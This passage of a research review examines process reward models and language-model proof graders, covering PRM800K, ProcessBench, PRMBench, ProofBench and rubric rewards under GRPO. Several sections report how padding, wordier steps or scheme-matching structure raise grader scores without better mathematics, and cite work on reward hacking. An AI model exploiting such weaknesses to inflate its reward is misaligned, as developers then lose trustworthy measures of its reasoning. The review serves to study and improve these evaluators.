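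The researchers think most of the gap on ProcessBench comes from the benchmark's more lenient rule on missing justifications. A model trained on their stricter labels will flag some true steps too early and lose points. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) follows a convention closer to ProcessBench's, which counts a false step after an omitted proof as an error but not the omission itself.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Across three points in a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the official first error rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. But the training data changed between the first two points, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they haven't tested the explanation directly. ProcessBench solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which would help the model trained on that dataset.

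Faulty labels could produce the same pattern. By the second point, the longer run had trained on proofs that the researchers later removed. Most of those proofs had failed on a sound step, so a model could have learned from them to flag steps that were true and fully justified. The researchers suggest auditing the early flags to see how many marked steps that really lacked a reason.

### Whose limits the labels inherit

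Continuation sampling labels a step wrong when the completer can't reach the known answer from it. The line "50 odd numbers, so 50 squared" gets a good label whether an expert or a guesser wrote it, because nearly every continuation will end with 2,500. On the circle problem, where the guesser's habit gives a wrong answer, the label will usually be bad. So the method detects a guess only when the guess is wrong, and it undervalues an expert's step when the completer can't follow the expert's method.

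LeanPRM labels a step wrong when its formal line fails for a reason that a language model classifies as mathematical. Lean could confirm that the odd numbers up to 99 add up to 2,500 by adding them, so the guesser might pass here too, unless the second model call flagged that the code and the prose gave different reasons. An expert who cites a real theorem could fail because the model writing the code got the theorem's name wrong.

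Better models would affect the two methods differently. A stronger completer can reach the right answer from more unusual but valid steps, so fewer of them are mislabeled, but it can also reach the right answer from more false steps, so more errors go undetected. If a model wrote better Lean code, fewer sound steps would fail, and Lean would still not accept false statements.

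## How trained reward models score reordered, padded and shortened solutions

A PRM doesn't necessarily repeat every mistake in its training labels, so researchers also test the trained model itself. One way is to change how a solution is presented without changing whether it is correct, then compare the scores. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on five PRMs.

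The researchers had a Llama 3 model write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. In half of the solutions, they had the model plant one plausible error near the middle and carry it through to a wrong answer. The three alterations they tested were reordering the steps, inserting restatements such as "Let me restate what we have so far", and putting words such as "clearly" before each step. After they discarded unusable cases, 4,687 solutions remained.

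### Reordered steps

One of their examples has three steps: a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10. The first two can be swapped because neither depends on the other, but the third must stay last. The reordering program tracks which step defines each variable and never moves that step after one that uses the variable.

The researchers then measured the correlation between a PRM's score for a solution and whether the final answer was right, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. They also counted how often altering a solution raised its score by more than 10%.

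| PRM | Correlation: original | Reordered | Padded | Scores up over 10%: reordered | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.253 | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.297 | 0.364 | 30.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.346 | 0.302 | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.399 | 0.345 | 21.5% | 47.6% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.159 | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Reordering lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.152, or two-fifths of its original value. Shihab and colleagues suspect that Math-Shepherd and Skywork confuse a step's content with its position. This is plausible for Math-Shepherd, whose training labels tend to rise as a solution nears the answer. RLHFlow's correlation was low to begin with, so it had little room to fall. Reordering barely changed the correlation of a small Llama model that only judged whether each solution was correct, from 0.340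 to 0.326.

The correlation can weaken because sound solutions lose marks or because flawed ones gain them. For Math-Shepherd, it was mostly the second. In the researchers' plot, the correct solutions' scores stayed roughly the same after reordering, while the corrupted solutions' scores rose. The average score rose slightly, by 0.021.

Shihab and colleagues attribute the drop to noise unrelated to correctness. Such noise would multiply the correlation by σ/√(σ² + τ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and τ is that of the noise. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, τ would have to be a third larger than σ, and the scores of correct and corrupted solutions would scatter alike. The plot fits that explanation badly because only the corrupted solutions' scores moved much.

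The reorderings are also unlike the ones a person would write. The program used three strategies, two of which relied on the PRM's own scores. One moved the highest-scoring movable step to the front, and the other moved it to the back. A mathematician who states a theorem before using it has a different reason for the order.

Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found, but the unchecked solutions probably contain others, and a PRM should give those low scores.

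Finally, this study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, experts found a faulty step in 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer. Two-fifths of the problems in EST-PRM also come from MATH, so some of its "correct" solutions may deserve a low score. Shihab and colleagues could still use their existing data to report the average score change for correct solutions alone, which would show whether reordering lowers the scores of sound solutions.

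### Padding and the average

Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores for all five PRMs, which makes the effect of padding easy to calculate. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and its writer inserts m restatements with an average score of s. If the original steps keep their scores, the new average is (kr + ms)/(k + m), and the change is

m/(k + m) × (s − r).

Padding therefore raises the average if the restatements score better than the original steps do, and lowers it if they score worse.

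In the invented three-step solution with scores of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.70, the last step is a sound leap and the average is 0.88. Adding three restatements that score 0.97 each raises the average by 3/6 × (0.97 − 0.88) = 0.045, to 0.925, without any new mathematics. The product falls from 0.66 to 0.60, and the minimum stays at 0.70. Padding can raise the minimum only if the extra lines change how the PRM scores the original ones, which can happen because a PRM reads each step together with everything before it.

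Padding raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases, the highest rate in the study. This may reflect a strong preference for long-windedness, but the study used the mean of the step scores, whereas the Qwen team favors the product or the minimum for PRMs of this kind.

The 10% threshold also favors solutions that start with low scores. A solution that averages more than 0.91 can't rise by 10%, because the scores stop at 1. One that averages 0.50 would rise by 30% if a restatement scoring 0.95 followed every second step. Many of the 47.6% may therefore be flawed solutions that padding made look better, rather than sound solutions that scored higher with every step spelled out.

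Padding solutions with restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027, so the restatements must have scored slightly lower than the original steps or reduced those steps' scores. Padding also lowered the score's correlation with correctness by 0.128, whereas neutral filler lowered it by only 0.012.

Confident wording had little effect. Putting "clearly" or "by definition" before the steps never lowered a PRM's correlation by more than 0.02, although it raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% in 13.9% of cases. This is mildly reassuring about bluffing, but these solutions still contained their arguments, which a real bluffer would leave out.

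### Wordier steps

A writer can also lengthen a solution without adding steps by using more words in each one. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened existing steps by duplicating text or having a language model paraphrase them at greater length. The longer versions consistently scored higher, even though the mathematics was the same.

The researchers then tried to remove this bias by subtracting a penalty proportional to a step's length and training a second model to estimate how much of the score comes from wordiness. They used the PRM to pick the best of 16 solutions by Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Across two sets of problems, the corrected PRM picked a right answer 61.5% of the time, up from 57.9%, and its picks were 41% shorter. When two other models wrote the solutions, accuracy rose by only about one percentage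 point, but the picks were again shorter. Choosing shorter solutions should have lowered accuracy if the extra words had been a sign of better reasoning.

This is the best evidence that some PRMs underrate brevity, but the shorter steps differ from the longer ones only in wording. They contain all the same inferences, whereas an expert's shortcut leaves some out. A length correction would also favor a solution consisting only of "the sum is 10". Since the researchers measured accuracy by final answers, a lucky guess would have counted as a success for the method.

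Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found much less sensitivity to wording. They had GPT-4o rephrase ProcessBench solutions or add and remove redundant language, then scored the original and edited versions with 7-billion-parameter PRMs from Qwen and Skywork. They used the lowest step score as the solution's score for Qwen's PRM and the last step score for Skywork's. For the vast majority of solutions, the score changed by less than 0.1.

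The two results are compatible. When a PRM chooses among 16 solutions, several may have almost the same score, so a shift of 0.02 can decide which one it picks. The same shift would rarely change whether a solution passes a threshold. A small preference for wordy steps could therefore noticeably affect selection, or a model that trains against the PRM for a long time, without causing the PRM to reject many concise solutions.

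### Solutions with half their steps missing

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, cut the first half of each solution, the second half, or everything except the box containing the final answer. Leaving only the box changed the scores most. Removing the problem statement instead changed them least, which suggests that the reward models mainly judged whether the solution was internally consistent.

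The researchers reported the size of each change but not its direction, so the results don't show whether the shortened solutions scored lower. The effect on selection is clearer, though small. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions to each problem.

| What the PRM saw | Right answers, average of four tests |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions | 66.5% |
| Solutions without their first half | 65.5% |
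| Solutions without their second half | 64.6% |
| No PRM, one solution per problem | 64.4% |

Without the second half, the PRM was hardly better than having no PRM at all.

Cutting a solution in half differs from skipping steps competently. The cut falls at the midpoint, whatever is there, so it can remove the definition of a variable that the remaining steps use, or the conclusion they lead to. A reader who knew geometry could fill the gaps in the geometry experts' plans, but a reader of Xu and colleagues' cut solutions may lack the information to do so, and it is reasonable for a PRM's score to change. A change is also reasonable when only the boxed answer is left, because even an expert who wrote only that would deserve no marks for reasoning.

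### Wrong steps that PRMs accept

There is much more evidence that PRMs accept wrong steps than that they reject right ones. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce eight kinds of errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, including a ninth category of only correct solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same benchmark for three more PRMs.

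| PRM | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% |

The first two PRMs in the table accepted about 95% of the correct steps but rejected only 17% of the wrong ones on average. Further down the table, the PRMs that caught more errors also rejected more correct steps, and GenPRM-7B rejected nearly half of them. The Skywork result is doubtful because Song and colleagues report a much higher overall score for that model elsewhere (65.1, compared with 36.2 here). A different cutoff between good and bad scores could explain the gap.

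About a quarter of the problems contain redundant or circular reasoning, which the benchmark counts as an error even when every statement is true. This penalizes a writer for saying too much, the opposite of penalizing skipped steps. PRMs rarely marked such steps down. They averaged 51.7 on these problems, where random guessing would score 50.

One of Song and colleagues' examples shows how far the labels can depart from validity. The problem is to compute

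(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8),

which equals 1/8. The altered solution reaches a product of sines and then turns to the formula for a sum of sines. It states that formula correctly, but the benchmark labels the step as an error because a sum is no use here. ReasonEval-7B gave the step 79 out of 100, which counts as a mistake on this benchmark but is reasonable if the question is whether the statement is true.

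ReasonEval-7B may have undercredited a valid step in the same solution. The step replaces cos 5π/8 with −cos 3π/8 and cos 7π/8 with −cos π/8 in one line, using an identity stated two lines earlier. The benchmark labels the step correct, and Math-Shepherd gave it 76.9, but ReasonEval-7B gave it only 20.5. A single step can't establish a pattern, but a larger study should look for similar cases.

The closest the benchmark comes to such a study is a set of 165 problems with several correct solutions each, which tests whether a PRM credits more than one method. PRMs averaged 95.3 on this set, close to the human score of 96.2. This result is encouraging for unlisted methods, but the set contains no wrong steps, so a PRM that accepted everything would get full marks. A language model wrote the solutions, which average 14 steps, so they probably contain few expert shortcuts.

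### The price of a stricter PRM

Agrawal and colleagues think PRMs accept too many wrong steps partly because most of the steps in their training data are correct. Their method, PRISM, trains a PRM to score the better of two possible next steps higher. Training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B this way reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

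How the researchers made most of the pairs matters for experts. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs, and the researchers increased this to roughly 220,000 by using a later step from the same solution as the bad example. In their illustration, a solver writes down the root of a quadratic equation before the intermediate simplifications. They say this step "may be mathematically valid" but comes too early.

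PRISM trains the PRM to score a step that comes early below the routine next step, even when an expert has soundly skipped the steps between. A PRM trained on the same kind of pairs, but far fewer of them and none with early steps, rejected 7.2% of correct steps and accepted 60.6% of wrong ones. The early steps may therefore be part of the reason the PRISM-trained PRM rejects more steps, both correct and wrong.

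Agrawal and colleagues defend the trade with a mathematical argument about selection. Suppose a fraction p of the sampled solutions are right, and a PRM accepts a fraction α of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction β of the right ones. If a developer picks one of the accepted solutions, and there are enough samples that the PRM always accepts some, the chance that the pick is right is

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

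If the PRM never accepts a wrong solution, α is 0 and an accepted solution is certain to be right, even if the PRM accepts only a few of the right ones. If it accepts every right solution and 10% of the wrong ones, and a fifth of the samples are right, an accepted solution has a 71% chance of being right, and more samples won't improve that. The researchers conclude that rejecting right solutions only slows the search, while accepting wrong ones limits how good the result can be.

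The formula supports that conclusion only for a PRM that makes one kind of mistake. If the PRM in the second case also rejected half of the right solutions, the chance would fall from 71% to 56%. If the only right solutions to a hard problem use a shortcut that the PRM always rejects, extra samples won't help. The argument also doesn't cover evaluation, where a PRM grades a single solution and an expert whose solution is rejected can't try again.

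Agrawal and colleagues have practical evidence for their priorities. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PRISM as the reward, it reached 42.5% accuracy on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM. Its accuracy on olympiad problems was slightly lower, at 4.0% instead of 5.0%. Catching more errors can therefore be worth giving some correct reasoning too little credit, at least for a weak model on easy problems.

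### An experiment with expert shortcuts

None of these studies directly measures how often PRMs undercredit expert shortcuts, because none of them tests a PRM on solutions that experts shortened themselves. An experiment to measure this would not be difficult. Mathematicians would solve a few hundred problems as they would for a colleague, then write out the same arguments in full. Someone would then copy each solution, short and long, and put a realistic error in the copy.

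One such set could contain the six-line factorization of x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4, the expert's single line, and a false version of each. Other mathematicians would check that the sound versions are valid and separately judge whether the short one tells its intended reader enough. The researchers could then tell whether a low mark was unfair or justified.

The main result would be the rate of undercrediting, which is how often the PRM rejects the short sound version on problems where it accepts the long sound version. With 400 such problems and a rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The researchers would also need to measure how often the PRM rejects the short flawed version. If it rejects mainly the flawed shortcuts, it can tell good shortcuts from bad ones, but if it rejects sound and flawed shortcuts equally often, it is reacting to their length.

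The researchers should report results using the minimum, the product and the mean of the step scores. The mathematicians could reorder their own solutions, which would avoid orders that only a program would choose. The researchers could also test a version of each short solution with one added clause of explanation, to see how many of the rejected shortcuts would then pass.

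## Grading olympiad proofs with strict and flexible marking schemes

Olympiad graders regularly see correct proofs that skip steps or use an unexpected method. Human graders usually score each proof from 0 to 7 with a marking scheme, but they can set the scheme aside when a good proof doesn't fit it. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models should be allowed to do the same.

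ProofBench contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three language models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, 435 proofs in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions. Human experts then scored the proofs, instructed to use the scheme as a detailed reference and not as a rigid checklist, so that a valid new method would get proper credit. When more than one expert scored a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

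### A correct proof that could score 5 out of 7

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial P of degree n, with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The marking scheme divides it into four parts.

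| Points | Step | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce the problem to n = k + 1 | Keep any k + 1 roots and ignore the rest |
| 2 | Find two divisors with a zero in the same position | Leaving out one root at a time gives n divisors. Each has a zero in one of n − 2 middle positions, so two must share a position |
| 2 | Find two zeros in a row | Those two divisors differ by only one root. Comparing them shows that the part they share has two consecutive zero coefficients |
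| 2 | Prove a lemma | A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and distinct |

For the lemma, the scheme awards two points for a "complete Rolle or Descartes proof", because the reference solution proves it with Rolle's theorem and again with Descartes' rule of signs. A solver could instead use Newton's inequalities. For a polynomial of degree N, let pₘ be the coefficient of xᵐ divided by the binomial coefficient "N choose m". If the roots are real and distinct, then pₘ² > pₘ₋₁ × pₘ₊₁ at every middle position. If pₘ and pₘ₊₁ were both zero, this would give 0 > 0, which is impossible, so the lemma is true.

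A grader who reads the scheme literally could give this solver no points for the lemma and 5 out of 7 overall. The scheme also caps a proof with a flawed lemma at 5, so a correct proof and a flawed one could get the same score.

A flexible grader still needs to check which version of Newton's inequalities a solver cites. A solver who cites only the better-known version, with ≥ in place of >, has named the right theorem but has not proved the lemma, because 0 ≥ 0 is not a contradiction.

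Another solver might reorder the steps, starting with the lemma and using it to show that no two divisors can have a zero in the same position. Since there are n divisors and only n − 2 middle positions, at least two divisors have no zeros, which contradicts the assumption. This proof never finds two divisors that share a position, so a very literal grader might withhold those two points as well.

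The experts who reviewed the generated schemes noticed that partial credit usually followed the path of the official solution. For a problem from another olympiad, the official human-written scheme instead based partial credit on the strength of the bound a solver had proved. The writer of such a scheme has less need to anticipate every method, because credit depends on what the solver proved. Ma and colleagues asked Gemini to list separate chains of steps for different legitimate approaches, but the schemes could cover only the approaches Gemini generated.

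### Strict and flexible instructions compared

Ma and colleagues gave three models the reference solution and the marking scheme and varied the instructions. The flexible instructions described the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script" and told the grader to match a different valid method to equivalent steps in the scheme. They also told it not to take marks off merely for reordered steps, different lemmas or a correct shortcut. The strict instructions required the grader to follow the scheme when assigning points.

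In the table, error is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, in points. Bias is the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score, so a positive bias means the grader gave too many points on average. Rank agreement measures how closely the grader's ranking of the proofs for each problem matches the experts' ranking, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Grader | Instructions | Error | Bias | Rank agreement |
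|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.964 | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.095 | −0.304 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.342 | +0.626 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.231 | +0.316 | 0.475 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.367 | +0.762 | 0.476 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.266 | +0.396 | 0.443 |

The strict instructions made o3 less accurate and the other two graders more accurate. Ma and colleagues conclude that a stronger model can apply a marking scheme flexibly, while a weaker one needs firmer guidance to avoid giving too much credit.

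The other columns suggest that strict instructions brought the weaker graders' scores closer to the experts' mainly by lowering them. Every grader's average score fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made o3 too harsh, because its average had been almost exactly right, and corrected about half of the other two graders' overscoring. But all three ranked the proofs slightly worse under the strict instructions, so a developer who wants to pick the best of several proofs might still prefer the flexible ones.

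These differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for o3's error under the flexible instructions is ±0.12, nearly as large as the gap between its two results. The averages also combine ordinary proofs with unusual ones, so they don't show how many points an unlisted method lost.

The experts' scores may not be a neutral standard for unusual proofs either. When o3 graded with a new scheme, written by the same model from the same prompt, its error rose from 0.964 to 1.156. So the experts' scores probably depended on the particular scheme they were given, even though they were free to depart from it.

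Graders still did better with a scheme than without one. With neither a scheme nor a reference solution, o3 gave 0.92 points too many on average. It overrated the weakest proofs by 1.7 points, but gave the strongest ones 0.8 points less than it did when it had both. A scheme can therefore help a grader recognize good work, provided the grader doesn't require every item on it.

### Small omissions and large ones

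The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the flexible instructions and takes the median score. Its scores were off by an average of 0.926 points. It had almost no overall bias, but it scored 12.2% of proofs at least two points too low and 10.8% at least two points too high.

Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' score by two points or more. Some proofs scored too low because ProofGrader required reasons for trivial steps. In one geometry proof, o3 had used coordinates correctly but mislabeled a point, and ProofGrader marked all the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified. Geometry scores were especially unstable because a proof often depends on a long chain of small facts. A solver could lose most of the marks for leaving a routine angle equality unstated, as the geometry experts did when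 they planned their proofs.

Other proofs lost marks for a false start. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, started again and reached a valid proof. The human graders scored the final argument, while ProofGrader also penalized the abandoned attempt.

The overcredited proofs show why telling a grader to overlook gaps isn't enough. In one, DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed that an expression could never be negative, and the rest of the proof depended on that claim. ProofGrader tended to treat claims like this as true but unjustified. It also gave high scores to proofs whose sections matched the marking scheme even though the central claim was wrong. The same habit of matching proofs to the scheme that marks down unconventional solvers can raise the scores of solvers who imitate the expected path.

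### The Open Proof Corpus rules

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) sets out explicit rules about which gaps in a proof to forgive. Its 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their countries' selection for it. They labeled more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, counting a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7.

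| Small fault, worth about one point | Fault that makes the proof incorrect |
|---|---|
| Skipping a step that follows without much reasoning or manual work | Calling a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious |
| Missing an edge case that is easy to settle | Leaving out heavy algebra, even after outlining the method |
| Making a small calculation error that is easy to fix | Generalizing from a pattern without proving it |
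| | Citing a theorem that a judge can't readily find online |

A proof could therefore contain two small omissions and still pass. On this point the rules are more forgiving than PRM800K's instructions, under which the proof that overlooked the root 0 of x² + x = 0 got the lowest label. A judge for the Open Proof Corpus could take off a point for the missing case and still accept the proof.

The expert's one-line factorization of x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 is a borderline case because judges could disagree about whether the missing algebra is a minor or serious omission. Citing Newton's inequalities would be acceptable because anyone can look them up, but the judge would still have to check which version the solver needed.

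Under the strictest rule, the judge should assume that a model doesn't know how to derive a step that it skips or calls trivial. This would be unfair to a mathematician writing for colleagues, but Dekoninck and colleagues had told the models to explain every step and not to skip calculations. They had also asked the models to say when they couldn't prove something, but the models admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those. An unexplained step was therefore weak evidence that the model could have explained it.

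About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, not because the rules were unclear. People can evidently apply rules about omissions fairly consistently, at least when the rules are this specific and the judges can ask a coordinator about difficult cases.

### Strict graders in training

Developers who use a grader to train a model need one that is fast and cheap, which often means a weaker one. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had to choose a grader to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. They tried five prompts with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, on 438 solutions that people had already graded. For each solution, they compared how far the model's score and the human score were above or below the average for that problem. This measure does not penalize a grader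 for being equally harsh on every proof.

The strict ProofBench prompt had the lowest error, at 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the flexible prompt and 1.57 for a prompt based on the Open Proof Corpus. This is better evidence for strictness than the ProofBench comparison, because lowering every score couldn't have produced it. With this grader, the strict prompt also improved comparisons between proofs.

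The wording of that prompt is confusing, though, because Qu and colleagues kept the instruction to match a different valid method to equivalent steps but also told the grader to "auto-penalize" any proof that omits a step in the scheme. A grader could give the Newton proof 7 points under one instruction and 5 under the other. The researchers used this prompt in the tests to choose a model as the training grader. They also left out the reference solution because including it slightly increased the error, so the scheme was the grader's only guide to what a good proof looks like.

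The trained model, QED-Nano, wrote proofs that an experienced evaluator found explicit and easy to follow. The evaluator called a competing model, Nomos-1, more concise and sometimes elegant, but said its style "makes hidden mistakes harder to detect". The strict grader may have encouraged QED-Nano's explicit style, but the model had also learned from proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, so the experiment doesn't separate the two influences.

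Demanding rigor can also lead to wrong answers. Qu and colleagues had models repeatedly grade and rewrite their own solutions, rejecting those that weren't rigorous enough. On problems with a final answer, QED-Nano's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The researchers explain that good solutions to such problems often skip details or make reasonable simplifications, and that the procedure replaced some of them with solutions that looked more rigorous but were wrong. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%.

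### Newer graders

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that leniency is still the more common fault when a grader has a marking scheme. The researchers tested 20 models and model settings on 48 solutions, which they made by planting errors in the reference proofs for the six USAMO 2025 problems. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with the reference solution and the scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them.

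With both documents, 18 of the 20 models gave too many points on average. GPT-5 gave almost one point too many, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many. Without the documents, some models became too harsh. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from more than a point too high to about half a point too low. Ma and colleagues found the reverse with o3, which was too generous when it had neither document. The two studies used different proofs and prompts, so it isn't clear that the newer models are more severe.

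The study provides little evidence about unusual methods, because every solution began as a copy of the reference proof. Only six of the 77 entries in its list of planted errors involve a correct but incompletely explained argument. Several of the companies involved have since released stronger models.

Ospanov and colleagues also found a way to reduce overcrediting without stricter instructions. Their grader writes a justification for every score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair each one is, concentrating on the most plausible scores. With Gemini 3 Pro, average overcrediting fell from 1.33 points to 0.34, and kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63. A smaller Qwen model also agreed more closely with the experts, but it went from grading almost two points too generously to grading one point too harshly. In principle, this approach should help an unconventional solver, because the grader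 has to make the best case for a high score before rejecting it. The researchers didn't test that.

### When it makes sense to reject an unexplained step

Strict grading can be sensible even though it rejects some valid steps. Suppose solvers leave 100 steps unexplained, of which 70 are valid and 30 hide a false claim. A grader who rejects them all loses the 70 valid steps but avoids the 30 errors that accepting them all would let through.

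If the two mistakes are equally bad, accepting everything is better. But passing a false claim may be much worse, for example if other mathematicians will build on the proof. Let p be the share of unexplained steps that are false, F the cost of passing a false one and V the cost of rejecting a valid one. Rejecting everything is cheaper when pF is greater than (1 − p)V, or equivalently when

p > V/(V + F).

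If passing a false claim and rejecting a valid step are equally bad, a grader should reject all the steps only when more than half are false. If passing a false claim is five times as bad, the threshold falls to one in six, so a grader should reject all 100 steps when 30 of them are false.

A grader can also try to tell valid steps from false claims, or ask each solver for the missing argument. In the invented figures below, a strong grader passes five false claims and a weak one passes 20. Asking carries a penalty of 0.2 per step. When asked, five solvers with false claims persuade the grader, and seven with valid steps fail to explain them.

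| Policy | False claims passed | Valid steps rejected | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, false claims five times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 30 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Reject every step | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Strong grader decides | 5 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Weak grader decides | 20 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| Ask for the argument | 5 | 7 | 32 | 52 |

When accepting false claims carries a heavy penalty, a weak grader does worse by using its own judgment than by rejecting everything, while a strong grader does better. This could explain why firmer instructions suited some of the graders in the experiments but not o3. If only ten of the 100 steps were false, accepting every step would bring a total penalty of 50, even with the heavier penalty for accepting false ones, and rejecting every step would bring 90, so strictness would no longer help.

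*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* includes a real example of how much the mix of correct and incorrect proofs matters. The researchers had a Qwen model judge a set of olympiad proofs, few of which were correct, first with a lenient prompt and then with a strict one. Only 18% of the proofs it accepted under the lenient prompt were correct. Under the strict prompt, 58% were, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

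On hard problems with a final answer, where half of the solutions had the right answer, strictness was much less attractive. Of every 100 solutions, the judge accepted about 37 right and 27 wrong ones under the lenient prompt, and about 8 right and 4 wrong ones under the strict prompt. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one count equally, the lenient prompt does slightly better. If accepting a wrong answer counts five times as much, the strict prompt does much better, although it rejects most of the solutions with right answers, some of which may have deserved rejection for bad reasoning.

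The researchers also tried judging each step separately and accepting a proof only if every step passed. A larger share of the accepted proofs were sound, but the judge rejected so many good ones that its overall accuracy fell. Even a judge that wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps would reject nearly half of all sound 20-step proofs, assuming its mistakes are independent.

When correct proofs are very rare, even a strong judge's approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The researchers asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two very hard problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them.

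A grader usually can't question a student whose exam is over, but a developer can send a model one more prompt to ask about its proof. The request can also be specific. For example, a grader who doubts the proof by Newton's inequalities can ask whether the solver means > or ≥ and why the roots in this problem allow it, without asking for the whole argument again.

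## Rewards for matching a rubric or a teacher's sequence of steps

A grader who doubts an olympiad proof can ask the model about it, but in training the score usually goes straight back to the model as a reward. The model then gradually stops writing whatever the grader undervalues. This risk is easy to see with rubrics because their arithmetic is simple.

### How a list of criteria becomes a reward

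Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure. A judge model decides whether a response meets each weighted criterion in the rubric for that prompt. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = (weight of the criteria met) / (total weight).

A criterion can also have a negative weight, for something to avoid, and the response earns those points by avoiding it.

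Here is an invented rubric for summing the odd numbers from 1 to 99, based on the solution that pairs them. The table shows the scores for three solutions, including one that pairs the numbers correctly but miscalculates 25 × 100 as 250.

| Criterion | Weight | Pairing solution | Theorem-first solution | Pairing solution ending in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the total as 2,500 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
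| Pairs the numbers so that each pair adds up to 100 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| States that there are 25 pairs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theorem-first solution is correct and proves the theorem it uses, but it gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a solution with the wrong answer or a guess of 2,500.

The effect of a 0.5 reward depends on the model's other attempts. Developers often train with GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses pair the numbers and earn 1, while two use the theorem and earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.875, and the adjusted scores are +0.58 for pairing and −1.73 for the theorem. Training then makes the model less likely to use the theorem, although all eight answers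 are right. With outcome supervision, all eight would get the same reward, so training would not favor either method.

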